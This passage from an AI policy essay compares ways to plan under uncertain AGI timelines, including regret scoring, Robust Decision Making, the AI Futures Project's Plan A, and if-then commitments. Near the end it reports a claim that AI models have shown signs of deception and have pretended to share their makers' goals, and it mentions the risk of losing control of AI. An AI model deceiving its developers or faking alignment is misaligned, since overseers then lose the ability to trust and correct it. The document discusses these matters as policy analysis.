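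The new policy's largest regret comes from the scenario with AGI after 2050, where the government pays for powers it doesn't use for decades. In another round of the test, analysts might therefore look for cheaper powers, or add a date on which the powers expire unless parliament renews them. The score of 34 depends on somebody noticing the danger in time to activate the rules. All the scores need revising as the years pass and decision windows close.

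### Robust Decision Making

Analysts can score four scenarios by hand. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed, uses a computer to run the same kind of test on thousands of scenarios. Analysts first write down the uncertainties outside the government's control, the policies it can choose, the results it cares about, and a model that links them. For AI, the uncertainties might include the year AGI first exists, how many years it takes to spread, how fast it improves afterwards, and how long a new agency takes to recruit staff.

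The computer then runs each policy through the model many times, changing the uncertain inputs on every run. Because the aim is to find where a policy fails, the analysts don't have to decide which run is most likely. They set a standard for failure, such as a regret above 20, and a program searches for a simple set of conditions that describes the failing runs. One common program starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice off the range of one input, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining runs.

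Suppose a capacity policy fails in 1,500 of 10,000 runs. The program might find that 1,200 of those failures occurred among the 1,400 runs in which AGI arrived within five years and the laboratory took more than four years to staff. That means 80% of the failures meet both conditions, and the policy fails in 86% of the runs that meet them. A government can hire faster even if it can't change when AGI arrives, so the analysts add a version of the policy with faster hiring and run everything again.

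In an early application of the method to climate policy, David Robalino and Lempert compared four options for cutting greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including the cost of new technologies and how quickly users of those technologies learned from each other. A search program picked 1,611 futures that were as different as possible. All of them reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to ten times.

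The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two options. The tax alone was best if new technologies spread easily and climate damage was small, while the combination was best in most other conditions. When each came second, the combination had a small regret and the tax alone had a large one. So people who disagreed about the climate and about technology markets could still support the combination. Robalino and Lempert then ran a computer search of the uncertainties they had not yet examined and found no future that would overturn this conclusion.

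People planning AI policy would have a harder time. Robalino and Lempert could discard any version of their model that failed to reproduce 50 years of data, but no such record exists for AGI. A model of AGI's effects could be run 100,000 times and be wrong in the same way every time because it rests on a false assumption, such as that an agency can always see what AI companies are doing.

### What people have tried on AI

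So far, people have mostly tested AI policies with written stories. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, challenges anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is doing what best serves its interests. Turner and Kokotajlo think that many proposals for managing AGI fail this test.

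Some proposals turn out to have little content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may have no idea which countries would do what. Other proposals leave out later steps. A plan to beat China to AGI usually doesn't explain what the winner would do with a one-year lead. Retraining programmes assume that AGI will be like earlier technologies, which left people other jobs to move into, but AGI could eventually do those jobs too.

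The best evidence for the method comes from the group's own planning. It was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that is superhuman at programming. While working out the details, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist and would take years to develop. It revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop the technology, and changed its current policy priorities too.

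Turner and Kokotajlo also use the method against laws that make AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, a company with a possibly dangerous system has a Chinese rival two months behind it, and they argue that the prospect of a lawsuit would hardly affect what happens next. They accept that liability might work in a future where the main danger is criminal misuse, or as one part of a larger package. Strict liability fails partly because of the particular scenario they chose, so a planner would want to score it in several others before dropping it.

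Scenario scrutiny is a lower hurdle than a full stress test because a policy passes if it works in one plausible future. The AI Futures Project says that passing isn't enough to make a policy good. It compares the written scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps a client reject bad plans but doesn't oblige the client to award the contract. It also says that even a one-page scenario is better than none.

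The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan's detail made its assumptions easier to attack. One reader commented that it seems to assume political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of the race with China by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. Semafor reports criticism from people who favour faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A planner could test the plan against their view too, by scoring a long pause in a future where AI is less dangerous than the plan assumes.

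Other proposals would have governments compare many futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which sets out the approach of the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. It recommends supplementing forecasts by evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) suggests RDM as a framework for the most advanced AI. It says brittle policies fail either because people can't agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or because they agree on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. It finds that AI companies' own safety policies are good at controlling one company's release decisions but weak at adapting to wider changes.

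*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) starts from what governments already do for other emergencies. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, has used scenarios to draw up a national list of the capabilities it needs. A similar exercise for AI would list far more capabilities than any government could afford, so the paper proposes favouring those that are valuable in many futures or give cheap protection against the worst ones. It warns that without an explicit process, governments may simply react to whichever risk is getting attention.

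A project proposal from 2026 comes closest to full RDM. It calls for an open-source model of AI governance that could generate tens of thousands of scenarios and that policy organisations would adapt to their own plans. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI. The proposal uses Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to show why written scenarios might not be enough. China might blockade chip exports, blockade the supplies that chip factories need, or invade. Each case could end in four ways for the factories. The United States might or might not have taken each of three steps: building factories at home, stockpiling chips and offering visas to Taiwanese engineers. That makes 3 × 4 × 8 = 96 combinations, without counting how other countries might respond.

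A shared model would save money, but if ten organisations adapted it, they could all miss the same failure. Separate groups of analysts would probably miss different ones. A government could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by having a second team build a model from different assumptions.

### Objections to the scores

The losses are guesses, but a table can make them look like measurements. The best protection is to work out how far off a loss could be before the choice changes. In the worked example, the most doubtful figure is probably the loss of 45 for capacity if AGI arrives by 2030. Capacity has the smallest maximum regret until that loss reaches 65, where capacity and strict rules tie with a maximum regret of 35. Even at 65, capacity has the lowest expected loss in the two-scenario comparison when the chance of early AGI is between about 17% and 44%. People who can't agree whether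 the loss is 40 or 55 can leave the question open, but those who think it might be 80 should work on it before going further.

Models can supply some of the scores. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares economic growth in a world where AI assists people with growth in one where it acts autonomously. On average, giving up autonomous AI through 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times existing annual GDP. The figure more than doubles depending on attitudes to risk. A calculation like this can estimate the economic cost of restraint, but someone still has to judge how much safety the restraint would provide.

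### Different scenarios and measures, different answers

Even with the scores fixed, the result depends on how the planner compares them. Minimax regret favours building capacity, but a planner who wants to minimise the worst possible *loss* would choose strict rules, which never lose more than 40 points, while capacity can lose 45. If the planner accepts losses of up to 40 points, strict rules are the only policy that passes in all four scenarios. If the limit is lowered to 20, capacity passes in three scenarios and strict rules pass in none.

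The choice of scenarios also affects the result. Without the scenario in which AGI arrives after 2050, strict rules and capacity tie, each with a largest regret of 15. A ministry that wanted strict rules could strengthen its case considerably by calling late AGI too implausible to test.

A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding a bad policy can change the ranking of two others. Suppose an adviser adds a complete halt to AI development, with a loss of 5 if AGI would otherwise arrive by 2030 and 80 in every other scenario. The halt's largest regret is 75, so nobody using minimax regret would choose it. But it lowers the smallest loss in the 2030 scenario from 30 to 5. The largest regret for capacity rises to 45 − 5 = 40, while the largest for strict rules stays at 35. Strict rules now rank ahead of capacity, even though neither policy's losses have changed.

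A planner should therefore report several measures and treat a disagreement between them as a reason to look for a better policy. In the worked example, capacity with standby rules has the smallest worst loss of the original options, 34, and the smallest maximum regret. It still ranks first if the planner adds the halt or drops the late scenario. A real repair may not do best on every measure, and ministers would then have to decide openly how much more loss they would accept in other scenarios to avoid the worst outcome.

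Checking more measures doesn't help with a future that nobody thought of. Derbyshire (2025) points out in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that surprises can go far beyond what people could have imagined from what they knew at the time. A computer search can find unexpected combinations of a model's inputs, but it can't add an input that the analysts left out. Including people who disagree with the planners will widen the range of scenarios, but it can't make it complete.

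### Vivid stories and inflated odds

Detailed scenarios can also mislead their readers. Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023) reports a talk on water planning in California by Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND. Parker warned that a good story can seem more likely because it is easier to imagine and remember. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less probable. For example, a hot future with large cities may seem more likely than a hot future, but it can't be, because every hot future with large cities is also a hot future. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

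If a story contains ten independent events, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Readers who find every step plausible might guess a much higher figure.

Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledge the problem. They think the biggest risk of writing a scenario may be relying on it too much. They recommend writing many scenarios with different starting points, and they recommend policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. RDM gives some further protection because its scenarios are short lists of conditions, such as early AGI and slow hiring, with no plot to make them memorable. In a written exercise, planners can keep the odds separate from the stories and use the break-even range to see how much the odds matter. In the worked example, a reader whose estimate rises from 25% to 40% after an exciting story would still choose capacity.

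### Whether scenarios improve decisions

In the most relevant experiment, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a way of managing a fishery that would meet several goals under great uncertainty. Two groups explored the options with a computer tool, which presented the future as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other. Parker, who worked on the study, gave more details of the design in a talk covered by Maven's Notebook. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and 5 of those also performed well over a wide range of futures.

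Both groups explored the options similarly and found high-value policies equally often. The scenario group chose the robust policies significantly more often, which Gong and colleagues attribute largely to its members paying more attention to the worst futures. Members of the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. The forecast group was the only one that had seen actual probabilities, and these didn't appear to help its members.

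This is fairly good evidence that scenarios steer people towards robust policies, but weaker evidence that they lead to better decisions in general, since both groups did equally well on expected value. Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how much protection against bad outcomes is worth. Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* describes a more ambitious original plan, which was to test whether scenarios help people *design* a successful strategy that isn't among their initial options. The published result concerns what people chose after similar exploration, so it gives little support to the claim that scenarios make planners more inventive.

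Better forecasts don't guarantee better decisions. *The Forecast Trap* uses a classic fisheries problem to show that choosing the model with the most accurate and precise forecasts can lead to clearly worse results. A government could therefore spend heavily on improving its forecasts of when AGI will arrive and still end up with a worse policy.

Scenario planning became popular long before anyone tested it properly. Phadnis et al. (2017) report that 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used it by 1981, but found only three previous experiments on whether it changed managers' judgement. All three used students, and the two that measured its effect on confidence reached opposite conclusions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits a scenario about a deregulated global market with convincing the delivery company UPS to invest in retail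 locations. But we can't tell from this what UPS would have done without the exercise, and companies have less reason to publicise scenarios that led them astray.

The fishery task was also easier than testing an AI policy in that participants had a model that calculated how each policy would perform, so they only had to use those results to choose well. People testing an AI policy have to estimate the results themselves, and no experiment has yet shown that scenarios make those estimates more accurate.

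## The case for planning around short timelines

A government that can't score its policies with confidence can still ask which mistake would be worse, and people who want governments to plan for AGI within a few years start with that question. A government that prepares for AGI in 2030 will have spent money too early if AGI arrives in 2050, but one that prepares for 2050 may face an irreversible catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2030.

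Sarma and colleagues call this the asymmetry of costs. If a government is unprepared, companies might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, AI systems might fail in high-stakes uses, and better-organised countries might pull ahead. A government that prepared 20 years too soon would apparently just have its testing laboratories, specialists and monitoring systems earlier than it needed them.

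### Which premises do the work

The argument needs five premises:

1. There is a real chance that AGI will arrive within a few years.
2. Being unprepared would then do enormous and partly irreversible harm.
3. The proposed measures would prevent much of that harm.
4. The same measures would cost little if AGI came late.
5. The government can't wait for better evidence, because the measures take too long to put in place.

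Let *p* be the chance that AGI comes early. Let *B* be the loss a measure saves in that case compared with waiting, and *C* the extra loss it causes if AGI comes late. Acting now has the better expected result when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The invented losses from the earlier stress test show how much the asymmetry argument depends on *C*. If AGI is late, building capacity adds only 7 points to the loss from waiting, so it needs only an 11% chance of early AGI to be the better choice. Strict rules reduce the loss from waiting by more than capacity does if AGI is early, by 70 points, but add 35 points if it is late, so they need a chance above 35/105, or 33%. An official who puts the chance at 20% should accept the argument for capacity and reject it for strict rules.

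The first premise is therefore easier to accept than critics often assume, since it doesn't require believing that early AGI is likely. But it isn't trivially true. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and presumably much less by 2030. Someone who accepts those answers might not reach even the 11% threshold.

The third premise gets too little attention. Even people who expect AGI soon are unsure which measures would help. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh is entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies. He is unsure, for example, whether the United States should restrict exports of AI chips to China. A larger American lead might persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but it might also make racing more attractive to the United States and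 prevent a deal both countries would otherwise have signed.

### The leverage argument

According to the leverage argument, present work should concentrate on the case where AGI comes early, because it makes more difference there. If AGI comes early, most of the preparation will be what governments do now, whereas if it comes late, later governments will have other chances to prepare and will know more about it.

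Suppose governments do one unit of preparation a year, and an extra unit is worth 1/*n* if they will have done *n* units by the time AGI arrives. The extra unit is worth 1/4 if AGI is four years away and 1/24 if it is 24 years away. If we give the early date a 20% chance and the late date 80%, the early case adds 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the unit's expected value, and the late case adds 0.8 × 1/24 ≈ 0.033. The early case adds more even though it is only a quarter as likely. This is one way to defend Ord's view that governments should spend more on early scenarios than the probabilities alone would justify.

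The calculation assumes that the same amount of work is equally useful on either date, which is false for work whose benefits build slowly. A research programme might produce nothing by 2030 and a great deal by 2045. AGI could also arrive so soon that almost no preparations would be ready. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time under the shortest credible forecasts, and conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do quickly.

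The leverage argument also assumes that acting now does not reduce later opportunities to act. But a government that loses public trust over a false alarm in 2030 may find it harder to act in 2045.

### Preparing for the worst without predicting it

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Chorev and Predd (2025) make a case that doesn't depend on a forecast. They recall three events that overturned American presidents' plans. The attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Revolutions across the Arab world pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East while he was trying to leave it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they generally hadn't planned for the most challenging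 form those forces might take.

Chorev and Predd think AI could bring greater disruption this decade, if not during the current presidential term. They want national security leaders to be ready to change their strategy, whether or not those leaders expect much from AI. That means thinking through the likely trade-offs now and finding practical steps that reduce the risks and make the United States more competitive. They argue that some ideas that seem unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight.

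Chorev and Predd's examples are all crises that happened. A fairer test would include crises that officials prepared for but that never came, along with what the preparation cost. The title is also stronger than the argument, since Chorev and Predd call for humility and debate between competing strategies. Writing a plan for an AI crisis costs so little that even a small chance of a crisis could justify it, but that reasoning doesn't apply to expensive rules that take effect before the crisis.

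### Plan A as a worked case

Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, goes much further. It would delay superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defines on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. The plan's default date of 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, though Kokotajlo expected it sooner. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

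In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo sets out four principles. Governments would ban intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster. AI companies would have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries could then catch up, so nobody would hold an overwhelming lead. Finally, the slowdown would be reversible. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing, so a new race would start from roughly the old level of computing power. To allow this without a war, the United States might put its new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada.

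The first step is an AI transparency law, which Congress passes in 2027 and which Kokotajlo says doesn't seriously change the situation. AI then dominates the 2028 election, and the winner makes a deal with China. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them all into data centres that each side can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause development at AI that matches or beats top human experts. They use this AI to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, and can extend the pause indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved.

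Marsh describes how the United States could start laying the groundwork for such a deal on its own. He suggests a joint committee of Congress to investigate the AI companies, a registry of AI chips, and a tested kit that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. He wants to start early because China is making more of its own chips and the world's stock is growing, so it will get harder each year for inspectors to account for them all.

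The last column of the table is an inference from how each step works, not a claim by the AI Futures Project.

| Step | Date in Plan A or Marsh's post | If AGI would arrive in the 2040s anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of Congress, expert staff, chip registry | Now to 2028 | Staff and registry keep some use if somebody maintains them; a two-year committee would finish far too early |
| Transparency law | 2027 | Still useful for the AI that exists |
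| US–China deal on chips and data centres | About 2029 | Could collapse before AGI is close |
| Ban on intelligence explosions | With the deal | Nothing to prevent for a decade or more |
| Pause at top-expert level | Mid-2030s | No AI at that level to pause |

The largest problem with a late date is that the deal may not last that long. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two. First, treaties collapse. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, inspectors might miss 1.5% of existing chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a country using them in secret could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat over ten years. Third, chips and training methods keep improving,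 so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI.

A deal that began in 2029 and lasted 10 to 20 years would end between 2039 and 2049, possibly just as AGI became feasible. The secret project would probably take longer in that future, because it too would lack whatever invention AGI still needed. The other two problems would remain. A reply to a reader's question about AGI in 2035 on the AI Futures Project's blog said the group would endorse basically the same policies, because it wants a plan that works on different timelines. This is believable for 2035, when the deal would still be in force, but much less so for 2045.

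Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regrets that almost nothing important happens in the plan before the deal with China. He would now put domestic rules first, because he thinks they would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the American companies would also slow their Chinese rivals. The plan's authors give anything like it only a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

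### What acting too early could cost

The first argument against planning around short timelines is that money and staff a government devotes to a speculative AGI crisis can't be used to address present problems or speed up beneficial uses of AI. Sarma and colleagues are more concerned that strict rules favor large companies, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than startups. They are also concerned that barriers to open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, could leave power with a few leading laboratories.

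That would worsen a danger that supporters of Plan A take seriously. Kokotajlo ranks concentration of power second among his concerns, behind loss of control of AI. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. Restricting the most powerful models to governments and trusted companies may prevent misuse, but it also gives them more power over everyone else. So precaution can increase one catastrophic risk while reducing another, and then *C* in the formula is no longer a small sum of money.

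Plan A calls for making research public and letting competitors catch up. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that publishing the research would make alignment rules far simpler to set and enforce. At present, outside evaluators have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public. However, publishing every method could also help someone build a dangerous model on hardware the deal doesn't cover.

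Early rules may also target the wrong technology. Plan A depends on today's most advanced AI needing huge data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a stricter proposal for a halt led by the United States and China, also limits how much computation companies may use for training. A much more efficient training method would weaken both schemes. The longer AGI takes, the more likely it is that governments will have to extend the controls from a few giant data centres to ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, Plan A might require tradable limits on consumer chips, a redesign that prevents AI training, or both.

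Strict rules could take away useful tools too, including AI that helps defenders find and fix weaknesses in software. Both proposals try to avoid this. The stricter one keeps access to current, safe applications. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States might start by requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development. He also thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, its spread over 20 years would change society as much as the internet did. These measures protect existing uses, but patients would still lose out if they needed a medicine that only a better model could have found.

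Ord fears that the public may also stop listening if the danger doesn't arrive when predicted. Sarma and colleagues reply that it makes little practical difference whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2030, because informed forecasts as a whole now predict much shorter timelines than before. The AI Futures Project chose a different default year for each of its two scenarios, partly to show its uncertainty. That may satisfy an official who reads the forecasts closely, but it would do less to satisfy a company that had lost two years of business to emergency rules based on the earlier date.

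### An argument that could justify any precaution

The formula has the awkward consequence that a large enough possible harm justifies almost any measure. With *C* still at 35 but *B* at 10,000, strict rules need only a 0.35% chance of early AGI to be justified. *Radical Optionality* comes close to accepting this consequence, arguing that if governments really believe transformative AI may arrive in the near or medium term, virtually anything they can do to improve the odds even marginally will be worth doing.

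This isn't enough to choose a policy, because a government with limited money and political support can't do everything that passes. It has to compare precautions with each other and count any catastrophic risks they create. Marsh's example is a law that would let the federal government pool computing power to increase the American lead over China. Such a law might make a race less dangerous for the United States, but it might also alarm China and make a deal less likely. If it cut one risk of catastrophe by a percentage point and raised an equally bad one by the same amount, it would have no net benefit, however large *B* was.

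People who make this argument often recommend modest steps. *Radical Optionality* begins with measures that would build regulatory capacity without creating significant barriers to innovation. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to prepare ways of verifying an agreement with China and to make sure companies can build data centres in America. Because these proposals keep *C* small, they answer the charge of extremism fairly well but give little support to the parts of Plan A where *C* is larger.

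### Which costs a government can reverse

Some of the cost of preparing for short timelines is purely financial. The 80,000 Hours summary of Plan A estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre. If AGI turned out to be decades away, a government could stop paying and move its specialists to other work on AI.

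A government can also repeal a strict rule, but it can't recover the companies that never opened or the research that nobody did. These losses are easy to ignore because the government can't count them. Lost trust may take years to return. Plan A's reversibility doesn't solve this problem, because destroying new data centres would undo growth in computing power but not the damage from years of unnecessary restrictions.

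Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between types of policy. They think security policy should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building a testing system too soon. They see aggressive near-term safety requirements as a bet on short timelines that governments should acknowledge and be ready to revise. An expiry date would make those requirements easier to drop, but it would do little for someone deciding this year whether to start an AI company under the rules already in force.

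## The case for adapting step by step as evidence arrives

A government worried about imposing emergency rules too early could draft them now and bring them into force only if evidence shows they are needed. This step-by-step approach, called sequential adaptation, is easy to confuse with waiting because neither puts the emergency rules into force immediately.

Adapting differs from merely waiting because the government prepares in the meantime. It needs a way to monitor AI, a prepared next step, and a trigger, which is an observable event that people agree in advance will lead them to review or change a policy. In the invented stress test, the testing laboratory did the monitoring and the dormant law was the next step. If a government merely waits, then once the danger appears it still has to notice it, agree on a response and build the means to carry it out.

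### How flood planners decide when to act

Water engineers have worked on this problem for longer than AI policymakers. After the flood of 1953, the Netherlands took about half a century to complete its programme of stronger dikes, dams and storm surge barriers, as ClimateChangePost recounts. The Dutch must now choose new defences without knowing how fast the sea will rise. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a method for such choices in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. The planner sets a long-term goal, commits to some actions now, and prepares a framework for choosing later ones.

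The method treats each action as good only up to a certain point. In an invented example, a coastal town's old dike is enough only until the sea has risen by 40 cm.

| Next defence | Years to build | Enough until the sea has risen by | Order it at (sea rising 1 cm a year) | Order it at (sea rising 2 cm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dike | 10 | 80 cm | 30 cm | 20 cm |
| Storm surge barrier | 25 | 150 cm | 55 cm | 30 cm |

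The town council finds the point at which to order each defence with a simple formula:

*trigger level* = *limit of the current defence* − *yearly rise* × *years needed to build the next one*.

The council measures the sea level every year and orders the higher dike once it has risen 30 cm, so that the new dike is ready when the old one reaches its limit. It doesn't need to know the sea level in 2100 to do this. If the sea is rising by 2 cm a year, the council has to order the dike at 20 cm and the barrier only five years later, while workers are still building the dike. It can't skip the dike, because at that speed the old one would fail after 20 years and the barrier takes 25. The council also has to keep houses off the land where the barrier would stand, or it will lose that option.

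The formula needs changing for AI, because many measures of AI capability have grown by doubling and not by a fixed amount each year. If a capability becomes dangerous at level *X*, doubles every *d* years, and the safeguard takes *L* years to put in place, then

*trigger level* = *X* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the safeguard takes two years to put in place. If task length doubles every six months, it will double four times in those two years, so the government has to start preparing when AI can complete tasks of 160/16 = 10 hours. If task length doubles every four months, the government has to start at 160/64 = 2.5 hours. A two-month error in the estimated doubling time can therefore make the trigger for action wrong by a factor of four. AI companies can also change what they build or disclose when they know they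 are close to a threshold, a problem that doesn't arise in planning for sea-level rise.

### If-then commitments

The best-known version of this approach in AI is the if-then commitment. It is a promise that if an AI model has a particular capability, particular protections will be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

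Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The commitment would apply if the model gave that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably kept such a person from getting the advice, and would have to store it so securely that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer who couldn't do both should not even keep the model.

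Researchers can't run the real experiment, so they approximate it. They can ask volunteers to attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI to learn where advice helps most. Both are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on an easy test probably can't do the dangerous task, but a good score doesn't prove that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by applying the protections once test results indicate that the capability is near. The flood council orders a dike 10 cm early for the same reason.

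If-then commitments could appeal to people with very different timelines. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year would expect strong protections next year, while someone who expects it in 2060 would expect little more than testing until then. Less is therefore wasted if AGI arrives later than predicted. A company can also work backwards from the commitment and hire security staff before it needs them.

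Karnofsky describes the work on if-then commitments as experimenting and prototyping, and warns that they may not be good enough in time if extremely dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years. He doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, so he thinks regulation will be necessary, and probably international coordination too. Early commitments can include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Companies may refuse to sign without such a clause, but it would release them during a close race, when the protections could matter most. If-then commitments also suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Three months after the first essay, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky argued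 for releasing early versions of risk management and improving them, as companies do with AI products.

Critics doubt that anyone will act when the condition is met. A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models showed signs of deception or pretended to share their makers' goals. It argues that companies should pause now because models have since done these things or come close. We can't know what people would have promised in 2020, but the post shows how easily a warning can come to seem normal once it arrives.

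Sarma and colleagues conclude instead, from a similar history, that indicators should guide regular reassessment rather than trigger automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers designed to remain difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think people will always argue about what crossing a threshold means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Regular reassessment is more flexible, but it also gives a reluctant government more room to do nothing. As a compromise, crossing a threshold could start a review with a fixed deadline and bring in temporary protections until the review is over.

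### What evidence each policy should wait for

Sarma and colleagues match each AI policy to the kind of evidence that matters for it. A single trigger for all AI policy would be too late for some measures and too early for others.

Security measures should respond to what a model has been shown to do, even if hardly anyone is using it yet. Governments therefore need staff who can test models, and access to those models before release. A laboratory demonstration isn't always enough evidence, because the threat also depends on practical barriers and on what defenders can do with the same tools. Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for revising plans as a whole. For example, a government that had assumed a long timeline should reconsider its plans if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

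Support for innovation shouldn't wait for any trigger. Research programmes take years to produce results, and computing infrastructure takes a long time to buy and build. A government that started and stopped them every time forecasts changed would waste money and fall behind competitors whose support was steadier.

Labour policy can respond to observed economic effects such as job losses, falling wages and rising productivity if disruption unfolds slowly. But Sarma and colleagues say governments need years of legislative and administrative work to fund better unemployment insurance, expand retraining, and create benefits that workers can take from job to job.

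Suppose AI displaces workers at an even rate over *D* years, and help becomes available *R* years after the losses begin. The share of these workers who lose their jobs before help is available is *R*/*D*, up to 100%. A government that starts from nothing might need one year to recognise the trend, two to pass a law and two to build the system, so *R* is 5. If it has already passed the law and built the system, it needs only the year to recognise the trend, so *R* is 1.

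| Period over which jobs disappear | Displaced before help if the government starts from nothing | Displaced before help if the system is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 25% | 5% |
| 10 years | 50% | 10% |
| 4 years | 100% | 25% |

The government can therefore wait for economic evidence before activating extra benefits, but it needs to build the payment system before that evidence arrives. Even if job losses take 20 years, a government that starts from nothing will be too late for a quarter of the workers. Building the system early also costs much less than paying benefits early, since most of the spending happens only if the jobs are lost.

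The calculation assumes that the help works, but retraining would do little good if AI could do the new jobs too. A government could prepare for this by making sure its system can also pay long-term income support, even if it never does.

### The evidence dilemma

Adaptation depends on evidence, but evidence about AI's risks tends to arrive more slowly than new capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

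Supporters of evidence-based AI policy have mostly worried about acting too early. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies to address it. They also wanted a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. Transformer, an AI news site, pointed out that this blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments.

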